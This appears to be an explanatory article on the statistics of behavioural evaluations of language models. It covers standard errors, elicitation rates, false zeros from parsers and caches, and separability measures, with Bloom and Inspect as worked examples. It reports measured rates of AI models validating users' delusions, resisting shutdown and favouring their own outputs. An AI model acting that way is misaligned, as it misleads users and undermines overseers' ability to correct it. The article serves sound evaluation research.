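# Score Variance and Standard Error as Tests of Whether a Behavioural Evaluation Can Tell Models Apart

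## How a behavioural score and its standard error are produced

A behavioural evaluation tests what a language model does, such as whether it flatters a user, hides a mistake or resists shutdown. Unlike an exam in mathematics or law, it has no answer key, so the tester gives the model a set of scenarios, each a prompt or a staged conversation, and a second language model, the judge, scores the responses using a written rubric. The published result is usually a mean score and standard error for each dimension, which is a single behaviour such as sycophancy.

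A small standard error is sometimes the mark of a good measurement. But the standard error also falls to zero when every response gets the same score, and then the test has not distinguished between them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the score and its standard error are produced, so this section follows a score through a real tool.

### From a description to a rate

In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source program that builds behavioural evaluations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's four-stage pipeline. The researcher supplies a "seed", a configuration file that describes the behaviour, specifies the models and can include example transcripts. One of the paper's seeds concerns delusional sycophancy, in which an AI validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse.

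In the understanding stage, a model reads the seed and describes the behaviour and how it would show in a conversation. In the ideation stage, it invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions that the model under test receives). For example, a user might believe that he talks to his pet by telepathy. In the rollout stage, an agent simulates the user and any software tools the scenario needs, and tries over several turns to draw the behaviour out of the model under test. In the judgment stage, the judge reads the transcript and gives it a "behaviour presence" score from 1 to 10.

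Bloom then summarises the suite as an elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For the release, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage. Anthropic also reported scores for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better. It scored 0.00 on delusional sycophancy, 0.10 on self-preservation and 0.43 on self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour oneself when acting as a neutral judge.

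Applying a threshold to the scores discards information. Five transcripts scoring 2, 2, 3, 8 and 10 have an elicitation rate of 0.4, and so do five scoring 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, although the first model mostly behaves well and occasionally fails badly while the second is always somewhat off. Bloom can also report the average presence score, which is 5.0 for the first set and 6.4 for the second.

The rate also depends on the seed, not just the model. When Gupta and colleagues added one example transcript to the seed for self-preferential bias, the measured rates rose. For this reason, they ask users to cite every Bloom figure with its seed.

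Anthropic has since merged Bloom with Petri, its broader auditing tool, and passed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the handover in May 2026. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, saves its scenarios as files, so a tester can run many models on the same ones. It also writes a rubric for each behaviour in bands of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A tester who keeps the old threshold of 7 with such a rubric will count a score of 7, the top of a middle band, as a full case of the behaviour.

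### Mean, standard deviation, standard error

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the scores on $n$ scenarios. The mean is their sum divided by $n$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single score from that mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

For the scattered set above (2, 2, 3, 8, 10), the squared distances from the mean of 5 add up to 56. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 3.7, compared with about 0.5 for the bunched set.

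The standard error is about the mean and not about single scores. It estimates how far the mean would typically move if the tester drew a fresh set of scenarios of the same kind:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The formula assumes that the scenarios in the test are a random draw from a much larger stock that nobody has written down, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". The quantity of interest is the model's average over that whole stock. Current practice in AI evaluation largely goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which sets out the formulas under this assumption. The draws also have to be independent. The formula treats ten light rewordings of one scenario as ten separate scenarios, although they carry less information.

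A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it:

$$\bar{x} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true mean. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is accurate only with a fair number of scenarios. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, by default uses a slightly larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. With 100 scenarios that multiplier is 1.98, which makes the interval only slightly wider.

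With pass/fail scores, the standard deviation follows from the mean. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let $p$ be the share of passes, which is then also the mean. A pass lies $1-p$ away from the mean and a fail lies $p$ away. The average squared distance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

and so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. (This divides by $n$ where the general formula has $n-1$, a negligible difference at 100 scenarios.) It is largest, at 0.5, when half the scenarios pass, and it falls to zero when all of them pass or all of them fail.

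An elicitation rate is a pass/fail score, since each transcript either reaches 7 or does not. For a single suite of 100, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.43 therefore has a standard error of 0.050, and its rate of 0.10 has one of 0.030. Anyone can calculate these from the rate and the number of scenarios alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the error bars in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for this reason, since they are a function of the accuracy and printing them adds no information. For averages on the 1-to-10 scale, the mean does not determine the standard deviation, as the scattered and bunched sets show.

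The error bars on Bloom's published charts show the standard deviation of the elicitation rate across the three suites, not the standard error of their average. Each suite normally gets newly generated scenarios, so this standard deviation is a direct estimate of the standard error of one suite, though a rough one because it is calculated from only three numbers. The standard error of the average over all three suites is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$.

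### Two models on 100 scenarios

Suppose model A passes 80 of 100 scenarios and model B passes 70. The standard errors are

$$SE_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.040, \qquad SE_B = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 0.046$$

In Bloom's terms these would be elicitation rates of 0.20 and 0.30, with the same standard errors, because $p(1-p)$ does not change when passes and fails are swapped.

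What matters for the comparison is the uncertainty of the gap. If the errors in the two means are independent, their squares add:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{0.040^2 + 0.046^2} = 0.061$$

The gap of 0.10 is 1.6 times this standard error, below the 1.96 required at the 95% level. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to +0.22, so it includes zero. Two models with identical true pass rates would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 100 scenarios, a gap of ten percentage points therefore does not separate the models, even though it looks like a clear lead in a results table.

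Checking whether the separate intervals overlap (0.72 to 0.88 for A and 0.61 to 0.79 for B), as many readers would, leads to the same conclusion here but is too strict in general. It adds the two standard errors, whereas the correct calculation takes the square root of the sum of their squares. With these standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of about 17 points, but a gap of about 12 is enough to separate the models at the 95% level.

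In Anthropic's chart of Bloom results, most of the GPT models have self-preferential bias rates between 0.53 and 0.61. With one suite of 100, the eight-point gap between the ends of that range is 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Pooling all three suites raises it to about 2.0, which is right at the threshold for telling two models apart. Even that overstates the evidence, because the comparison picks out the highest and lowest of several models after the fact. On delusional sycophancy, the same chart shows Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.88 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.00, a gap that is clear without calculating a standard error.

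### Scenarios, runs and models

Scores in a table of results vary for three reasons: some scenarios draw out a behaviour more readily than others, the same model may respond differently when given the same scenario again, and models differ from one another. Only the differences between models matter when comparing them, and the other two sources of variation are noise.

For a single model, the noise splits into two parts that add up:

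$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between scenarios} + \text{average variance between runs of one scenario}$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Wang calls its two parts data noise and prediction noise. The total doesn't show which part is larger. Model A's 80% might mean that it always passes 80 of the scenarios and always fails the other 20, or that it has an 80% chance of passing each one. A single run of the suite gives a standard error of 0.040 in both cases.

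Repeated runs show whether each scenario's outcome is fixed or random. Suppose a tester runs every scenario five times and averages the results within each scenario. If the outcomes are fixed, the standard error stays at 0.040, because the extra runs repeat the first results. If every run is a coin toss with an 80% chance of heads, the standard error falls to 0.018. Inspect does this averaging by default before it computes the standard error, so $n$ remains the number of scenarios. A tester who instead treated the 500 runs as 500 independent scores would report 0.018 in both cases, which is less than half the true figure when outcomes are fixed.

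A model's score is therefore uncertain even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Each model's number correct would shift by about 5 from one random set of questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that the second model is better.

The size of each part depends on the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks accounted for 0.59 to 0.95 of each model's score variance on a coding benchmark, more than differences between runs. Wang found the reverse on most benchmarks, with more noise from repeated runs than from questions. The findings are compatible because Wang looked at the difference between two models on the same questions, which cancels out most of the difficulty the models share. Both results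 come from tests with correct answers, though, and it is unclear how well they carry over to judged behaviour.

For Bloom, Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and compared the presence scores. Scores varied little from run to run in scenarios that almost always or almost never drew out the behaviour. They varied a lot in scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the conversation could push the score up or down. Variance within single scenarios shows the same pattern as $p(1-p)$.

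The effect of conversation length is less settled. Gupta and colleagues report higher variance in longer interactions. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found unusually little variation between runs on MindEval, a benchmark of ten-turn therapy sessions, and explains this by randomness averaging out over the turns. The setups differ too much for either result to predict the variance of a new suite, so a tester who wants to know it has to repeat some scenarios and measure it.

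A design with one run per scenario cannot separate a model's particular difficulty with a scenario from random variation between runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per scenario. The paper also treats the model, not the scenario, as the object of measurement. Much earlier work of this kind measured how consistently a procedure scores individual items, but a procedure can score items very consistently and still give every model the same mean.

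### Telling models apart and telling behaviours apart

A table of behavioural scores has models along one side and dimensions along the other. People use it to compare models on one dimension, such as which model is more sycophantic, and to compare dimensions within one model, such as whether it is more prone to sycophancy or to self-preservation. A test can do well on one of these comparisons and fail completely on the other.

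If every model scores 9 out of 10 for honesty and 6 for warmth, each with a standard error of 0.1, the three-point gap is about 21 standard errors of the difference. The test then easily distinguishes honesty from warmth, but it gives no grounds for ranking the models, because their scores are identical.

Standard errors do not account for differences between the tests used for each behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.43 on self-preferential bias and 0.10 on self-preservation, but the scenarios differed in content, length and rules. Gupta and colleagues tested self-preferential bias in a single turn and counted any choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever reason the model gave. The self-preservation scenarios ran for five turns in a simulated environment. The gap between the scores may be due partly to the model and partly to the tests, and running more scenarios of the same kind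 would not show how much is due to each.

Petri removes part of this problem because its judge scores the same transcript on many dimensions at once. The built-in set has 38, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The rubrics still differ, so a 4 for one behaviour may not be as serious as a 4 for another. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to compare runs on the same dimension and put less weight on absolute scores, because judges are more consistent within one rubric than across several.

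## What a standard error near zero does and does not show

Some tables of behavioural scores show a standard error of 0.00 beside every model. One reader takes this for precision. Another suspects that the test gives every model the same mark, and that suspicion rests on an argument like this:

1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scenarios.
2. With a modest number of scenarios, a standard error near zero therefore means that a model's scores are nearly identical.
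3. This holds for every model in the table.
4. The models all share the same nearly constant score.

Therefore the test cannot tell the models apart.

The conclusion follows from the four premises together, but it depends almost entirely on premise 4, that the models share one score. The other three premises give no reason to believe premise 4.

The scores for one dimension form a grid, with a row for each scenario and a column for each model. A model's standard error depends on how much the scores vary within its column, while separating two models depends on the difference between their column averages. If each column repeats a single number, every standard error is zero, but the models' averages can still differ.

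If the column averages are equal, the means cannot rank the models, whatever the standard errors are. Two models with the same mean can still differ in how their scores are spread. Premises 1 to 3 add only that these models don't, because their columns are constant and equal.

A test can also have large standard errors and still fail to separate any models. If every model passes the same 50 of 100 scenarios and fails the other 50, each has a standard error of 0.050 and they all tie. One real benchmark partly resembles this case. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and all twelve answered 148 of them identically. Those questions make the benchmark larger but contribute nothing to the gap between any two models. The remaining 258 still separated the top of the ranking from the bottom.

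### From the standard error back to the scores

Premise 2 needs the words "a modest number of scenarios". Turning the formula round gives the standard deviation:

$$s = SE \times \sqrt{n}$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard error of 0.005 with 100 scenarios means a standard deviation of 0.05, so the scores are tightly clustered. With 10,000 scenarios, the same standard error means a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about as spread out as scores on that scale can be. A reader therefore needs to know the number of scenarios, $n$, to tell from the standard error whether the scores are clustered or spread out.

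Miller recommends printing the number of questions beside the standard error. His example compares two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, with 5,000 questions, they score 65.5% and 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, with 164 questions, they score 83.6% and 86.7%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points. If the errors are independent, the 2.5-point gap on MATH is about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, while the 3.1-point gap on HumanEval is only about 0.7. The standard errors on MATH are small because it has many questions, not because scores vary little from one question to the next.

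Even when the standard error across 100 scenarios is near zero, one score can be far from the rest. Ninety-nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.4 have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.005. If the dimension is resistance to shutdown, that one transcript may matter more than the other 99, so it is worth checking the lowest and highest scores before treating a column as constant.

When 100 scenarios are each scored once as pass or fail, a single failure produces a standard error of 0.010. A smaller standard error means that the model passed every scenario or failed every one.

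### Five invented benchmarks

The cases below all have standard errors of 0.010 or less. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Mean scores | Standard error of each | Does it separate the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scenarios, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 100 scenarios, each model always gets its own fixed score | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 pass/fail scenarios, every model passes 99 | 0.99 for all | 0.010 | No |
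| 100 scenarios, the judge always answers 0.8 | 0.80 for all | 0 | No |
| One scenario, run 100 times with identical output | Any | 0 if computed over the runs | Only on that scenario |

Premise 2 is false for the benchmark with 10,000 scenarios. The scores vary widely, and the standard errors are small only because there are so many scenarios. The gap of 0.10 between the models' mean scores is 14 times the standard error of the difference.

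The two models with fixed scores are the clearest counterexample, because premises 1 to 3 all hold and the scores still separate the models perfectly. The usual calculation fails here because it would divide the gap by zero, but we can instead count how often each model came out ahead. The same model did so on all 100 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and each model were equally likely to win each one, this would be like a coin landing the same way up 100 times in a row. The pattern doesn't show why the scores differ, since a judge that rewarded one model's layout could also produce it.

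On Bloom, Claude Opus 4.5 had a delusional sycophancy rate of 0.00 with a standard error at or near zero, yet the test still showed a large difference between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benchmarks on which every model scores 0.99 or 0.80 both satisfy premise 4, but for different reasons. In the 0.99 case, the scenarios may be too easy for these models, or the models may behave alike. A model that behaves worse would presumably score lower, so the benchmark fails to tell models apart only within this set. In the 0.80 case, the judge always answers 0.8, so it would give the worse model the same score. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that error bars reflect sampling noise and don't reveal a badly calibrated judge, and this judge is an extreme case.

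Running a single scenario 100 times fails in a different way. It may well give two models different scores, and those scores may be perfectly repeatable, but they give no information about how either model would do on other scenarios. The standard error near zero shows only that the score is repeatable on that one scenario, when the tester probably wanted to learn about the behaviour in general.

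Published criteria for a weak benchmark are also based on differences between models. *Benchmark^2* (2026) describes a benchmark as having limited use if all models score similarly whatever their actual differences in ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines saturation as a reduced range among the models of interest, "often but not always near a scale ceiling". Neither criterion requires a small standard error for each model.

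### When a shared score does follow

On a bounded scale, mean scores near one end can be enough to establish premise 4. If every model averages at least 0.99 on a scale with a maximum of 1, no two means can differ by more than 0.01.

With pass/fail scores and a modest number of scenarios, a standard error near zero implies a mean near 0 or 1, because $p(1-p)$ approaches zero only as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The evaluator still has to check whether all the models have means near the same extreme, because a model that always passes and a model that always fails both have a standard error of zero.

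On a graded scale, a small standard error shows that the scores are close together but not where on the scale they fall. On a 1-to-10 scale, for example, a model can score exactly 7 on every scenario, which leaves room for another model to score 4 or 9.

Converting graded scores to pass/fail can create a tie between models with different scores. Suppose one model gets a Bloom behaviour presence score of 1 on every transcript and another gets 6 on every transcript. With the threshold at 7, both have an elicitation rate of 0.00 and a standard error of zero, even though their average presence scores are five points apart. A tester who finds several elicitation rates of zero should look at the presence scores the judge already gave.

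UK AISI's *ANIMA* scores how models reason about animal welfare on 13 dimensions, some of which separate models far more than others. The published results cover four models. On control questions, which check that a model limits moral concern to things that could plausibly be sentient, the means are 1, 0.986, 0.986 and 0.971, a range of 0.029. On citing scientific evidence about animals' capacities, they are 0.195, 0.125, 0.325 and 0.338, a range of 0.213.

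The results table gives no standard errors, so the differences on evidence may be partly noise. On the control questions, though, the end of the scale alone rules out a large gap between these four models. That is not necessarily a defect. A control question is there to catch a model that worries about the welfare of rocks, and a test-writer would hope for every sensible model to pass it. (The documentation has the judge assign 0 for meeting a criterion and 1 for failing it, which sits oddly with its advice on reaching high scores. The four models crowd one end of the scale under either reading.)

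### Zeros from repeated runs

Except for the single scenario run 100 times, the zeros discussed so far have been real properties of the scores. Software can also produce a standard error of zero by measuring the wrong variation.

If a model passes the same 80 of 100 scenarios every time, five runs of the suite give five means of 0.80, with a standard deviation of zero. The resulting "0.80 ± 0.00" measures how repeatable the model is on these scenarios, but the standard error over scenarios is still 0.040. Bloom's error bars avoid this problem because each suite normally has new scenarios.

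By default, Inspect averages the runs within each scenario before it computes metrics, so repeated runs don't count as separate observations. (Its documentation calls a scenario a "sample" and a repeated run an "epoch".) UK AISI notes that if a tester turns the averaging off, ordinary metrics receive every run separately. One scenario with 100 identical runs then becomes 100 identical scores, with a standard error of zero. The averaging also doesn't apply to scores that a tester stores in a sample's metadata. Inspect keeps the metadata from the first epoch, so a custom metric that reads its scores from there ignores the later runs.

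A report can lead readers to count repetitions as separate questions even if it doesn't do so itself. *Which AI Cares Most About Animals?* describes an earlier version of ANIMA with 114 questions, each repeated ten times per model, and gives the total as 1,140 samples. A reader who uses 1,140 instead of 114 in the formula may get a standard error up to 3.2 times too small. Even 114 may be too high a count of independent questions if several prompts come from one template. ANIMA fills some templates with every combination of, say, animal and action. A tester could group prompts by template using the `cluster` option in Inspect's `stderr()`, which is meant for related scenarios.

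The bootstrap is another way to keep each scenario's runs together. An engineering post from the job-search company Indeed, *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), recommends drawing inputs (here, scenarios) at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each input drawn, and recomputing the score. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed scores form a 95% interval. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-answering and agentic benchmarks and found that those that ignored the grouping of runs within scenarios gave biased estimates.

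The bootstrap cannot add variation that the data lack. If the test has only one scenario, or if every score is 0.8, every resample has the same mean and the interval has zero width. So when the formula gives a suspicious standard error of zero, getting zero again from the bootstrap adds no information.

### Zeros from settings and missing data

Repeated runs are uninformative when decoding is deterministic. At a temperature of 0, a model picks its most probable next piece of text at each step, so the same input tends to give the same output. An example in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* sets a judge's temperature to 0.0, which makes sense for reproducible scores. But a judge for which a 7 is only slightly more probable than a 6 will then give a 7 every time. The lack of variation between its repeated scores comes from the setting and does not show that the case was clear-cut. Responses to different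 scenarios still vary, so the standard error over scenarios is still meaningful.

A standard deviation cannot be estimated from a single scored scenario, because the formula divides zero by $n-1$, which is also zero. Software handles this case inconsistently. According to *STDDEV*, from the data company TIBCO, the `STDDEV` function returns zero for one row of data, while `STDDEV_SAMP` returns a null value. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, divides by $n$ unless the user asks for $n-1$, so its default standard deviation for one score is 0.

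For Inspect, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* defines `stderr()` as the standard error of the mean but does not specify what it returns for one sample. The tester can run one scenario to see what the installed version prints, but should disregard the result if it is zero. By default, Inspect averages over epochs before calculating the standard error, so 100 runs of one scenario also reach `stderr()` as one number.

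A large test can shrink to a few scored scenarios without the tester noticing. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that when Inspect's built-in scorers cannot find a valid answer in the tested model's output, they count it as wrong and include a 0 in the mean. When they cannot read the judge's verdict, they leave the sample unscored and out of the mean. The log records both `scored_samples` and `unscored_samples`, but Inspect counts these after averaging over runs. A scenario with one correct run and one unscored run therefore averages to 1.0 and counts as fully scored, so the individual runs need checking as well.

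### Zeros from parsers and caches

A parser is the code that turns a response or a verdict into a number. If it returns a default value whenever something goes wrong, a fault that affects every scenario gives them all the same score, which makes the model look very consistent.

Inspect's default conversion prints a warning and returns 0 when it receives a list or a dictionary. Suppose a judge scores 13 dimensions and the scorer passes all 13 as one dictionary to a plain `mean()` and `stderr()`. Every scenario then counts as 0 for every model, so the standard error is also 0. All four premises of the argument hold, and the test cannot separate the models in that state. But the fault is in one line of code, and the judge's scores may separate the models well.

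Faults of this kind occur in maintained software. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a September 2026 correction to multiple-choice scoring, which had marked answers wrong if the model put the letter in bold or in mathematical notation. This bug could push the score of a model that consistently formatted its answers this way towards zero. A correction in October fixed two scorers that had raised scores by giving full marks, whatever the model answered, whenever text clean-up left the reference answer empty.

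*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) explains why GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the original procedure. The benchmark's code allowed only five tokens for an answer, and the model's server rejected that setting. The scorer then extracted "answers" from the error messages. On 1,000 questions, a score of 0.3% would have a standard error of only about 0.002, even though this score did not measure the model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

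The fault may also lie in the scoring standard. *How can we increase consideration for animal welfare in AI* describes MANTA, a test of whether models hold to animal welfare principles under pressure over several turns. In early runs, the scorer treated any engagement with a question as a possible compromise, and it failed a model that had argued for a cricket's welfare in answer to a question comparing a cricket with rocks. The developer found this by reading the evaluation results and reduced the problem by rewriting the ideal response that the scorer used for comparison. If every model had engaged with every question, such a scorer could have failed them all.

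Caching produces a false zero elsewhere, in the estimated variation between a judge's repeated judgements. A cache stores the reply to a request and returns the stored copy when the same request comes again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand sent each response to the same judge three times to measure the judge's inconsistency. The gateway between his program and the models initially returned byte-identical cached replies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the estimated variation was zero. Any judge studied through that gateway would have looked perfectly consistent. Anand caught the error because he had logged response identifiers.

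The cache does not affect the standard error over scenarios in the same way, because each new response produces a new request. A results table could therefore show ordinary standard errors even if the separate estimate of judge noise was worthless. Inspect has logged response identifiers for model calls since version 0.3.277 (October 2026), which makes this check easy to repeat.

Anand also found that some reasoning models, used as judges, returned empty replies because the token limit allowed for a score but not for the reasoning before it. The study's nominal panel still included those judges. If a pipeline replaced empty verdicts with a default score, the same fault would make a judge appear perfectly consistent.

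The table below lists the causes of a near-zero figure, including zeros in the variation between runs or repeated judgments.

| Cause | Identifying sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Very many scenarios | The standard deviation is large | Multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Each model has its own constant score | Errors are near zero but the means differ | Read responses from each model to see what the judge is rewarding |
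| Scores at one end of the scale | All means lie near the same end | Add a model known to behave differently |
| Judge gives one score to everything | Good and bad responses get the same score | Give the judge a deliberately bad response |
| Threshold hides graded differences | Rates are all 0 or all 1, while the original scores differ | Compare the average scores before the threshold |
| Error computed over runs | $n$ is the number of runs, or scenarios times runs | Average within each scenario, then recompute over scenarios |
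| Deterministic decoding | Repeated outputs match but have different response identifiers | Repeat some scenarios and judgments at a higher temperature |
| One scored scenario | `scored_samples` is 1 | Count the distinct scenarios with a valid score |
| Parser returns a default | The constant equals the default, often 0, and the log may contain warnings | Compare raw responses and verdicts with the recorded scores |
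| Cached calls | Repeated outputs match and share a response identifier | Turn the cache off and repeat the calls |

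## Measures of how well a test separates models

A test separates models when their true mean scores are far apart relative to the measurement error. This ratio of spread to error is the test's discriminating power. Researchers calculate it for one pair of models, for all pairs, for the whole set or for only the top-scoring models, and the results can differ. All of these measures need an estimate of the error, which many benchmark papers leave out. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues, who found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

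### The gap between two models

For a single pair, the measure is the gap between the means divided by its standard error, with 1.96 as the threshold at the 95% level:

$$z = \frac{|\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B|}{SE_{A-B}}$$

If both models ran on the same scenarios, the standard error should come from the difference between their scores on each scenario, because subtracting the scores cancels the effect of difficulty that is common to both. Treating the two sets of scores as independent usually makes the standard error too large.

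Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. An agent passes a chain if its final code passes every hidden test. On first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 passed 170. The two rates are 1.5 standard errors apart if they are treated as independent. But the models had the same result on 221 chains. Of the other 59, Opus 5.5 alone passed 38 and Opus 5 alone passed 21. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 4% of the time. The same calculation applies to an elicitation rate scored by a judge, even though these programming tasks have right answers.

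The ratio doesn't show whether a gap matters, since with enough scenarios a gap of 0.001 will pass the threshold.

### The share of pairs that differ

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, extended the comparison to a whole set of models. Their "separability with confidence" is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With $m$ models it is

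$$\text{separability} = \frac{\text{pairs with non-overlapping intervals}}{m(m-1)/2}$$

The paper that introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, compared it with MT-Bench, an older judged benchmark. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. Yet MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses. A benchmark can evidently rank models roughly correctly while leaving most individual comparisons uncertain.

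The share of pairs separated depends on the statistical test as well as the benchmark. Of the 45 pairs among Cuadron and Gupta's ten agents, a paired test separated 26 and an unpaired test separated 20. Even if all the agents were equal, testing 45 pairs at the 5% level would separate about two on average. When Cuadron and Gupta applied a Holm correction, which allows for the number of comparisons, 17 of the 26 remained. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than an unpaired test at the same level, so shares from different papers aren't directly comparable.

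A bigger problem is that the share doesn't show which pairs differ. On SlopCodeBench, another coding benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta found 27 separable pairs out of 105 under one scoring rule and 46 under another. Both rules only separated strong models from clearly weaker ones. They didn't separate any two neighbours in the ranking or any two of the top five.

Counting only neighbouring pairs has its own flaw, because neighbours tend to be closer together on a longer leaderboard. Liu and colleagues, whom Cuadron and Gupta cite, could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty entries on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Those entries span 8.8 percentage points, so neighbours differ by an average of 0.3 points, or fewer than two of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

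The share can also vary a lot within one benchmark. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), which tests reasoning over tables, reports 38% on one of its datasets, more than 71% on another and 79% with all of them pooled. This is a reason to calculate a separate figure for each dimension of a behavioural evaluation.

### Reliability

Reliability compares the between-model spread with the error directly. Write $\sigma_M$ for the standard deviation of the models' true means and $SE$ for the standard error of each measured mean:

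$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + SE^2}$$

Suppose the standard error is 0.02. If the between-model standard deviation is also 0.02, then

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} = \frac{0.0004}{0.0008} = 0.50$$

If the between-model standard deviation is 0.10, then

$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.02^2} = \frac{0.0100}{0.0104} = 0.96$$

The standard error is identical in both cases, so it can't reveal by itself which case a tester has.

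Reliability is the correlation to expect between the models' scores on two runs of the test with fresh scenarios. If the true means and the errors follow normal distributions, it also gives the chance that two models picked at random come out in the right order. That chance is 75% at a reliability of 0.50 and 94% at 0.96. (A test with no reliability at all would get 50%.)

The true means can't be observed, and error makes the measured means spread out more than the true ones. A tester can estimate $\sigma_M^2$, the variance of the true means, by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured means. If the models were tested on the same scenarios, the standard error should again exclude the error they share.

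Very different sets of models can have the same high figure. The table below shows three invented sets of ten models, in which each model's score has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent. Two models count as separable if their true scores differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

| True means of the ten models | Reliability | Separable pairs | Gap between first and fifth |
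|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, 0.03 apart | 0.95 | 36 of 45 | 0.12 |
| Two tied groups of five, 0.20 apart | 0.97 | 25 of 45 | 0 |
| Nine tied, one 0.30 below them | 0.96 | 9 of 45 | 0 |

Only the test with evenly spaced scores would help a buyer choose among the best models, though someone who wants to catch a badly behaved model might be satisfied with the test that singles out the lowest-scoring one.

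Every stable difference between models counts as signal when reliability is calculated, including one caused by a judge favouring a particular layout. Reliability is also hard to estimate from few models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand used 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration, and the uncertainty in the between-system variance still exceeded 100% of the estimate. He therefore gives more weight to the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't depend on that variance.

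### The same test with different models

How well a test separates models depends on which models are compared, as Cuadron and Gupta's results show. Across all ten agents, completion rates have a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. The pairwise counts imply a standard error of about 2.2 points per agent, excluding error shared across agents, which gives a reliability of about 0.93. Seven of the agents, however, score between 45.4% and 51.8%. Among these, the standard deviation is 2.8 points, the standard error is still about 2.2, and reliability falls to roughly 0.4. Choosing agents from the middle of the ranking necessarily narrows the spread, and an estimate from seven agents is crude, but it is consistent with the pairwise counts, in which only two of the 21 pairs within the group are separable.

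Anand found the same with judged benchmarks. On a set of prompts he had selected because systems scored differently on them, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores, but only 1.9% among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard the share fell less, from 19.2% to 15.7%. He concludes that discriminating power depends on both the benchmark and the population of systems, and calls it "a property of the pair, not of the benchmark alone".

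Evaluators also have to define what counts as a "model". On MT-Bench, the prompt configuration accounted for 55.7% of the variance between Anand's systems, so much of the apparent difference between models came from their prompts.

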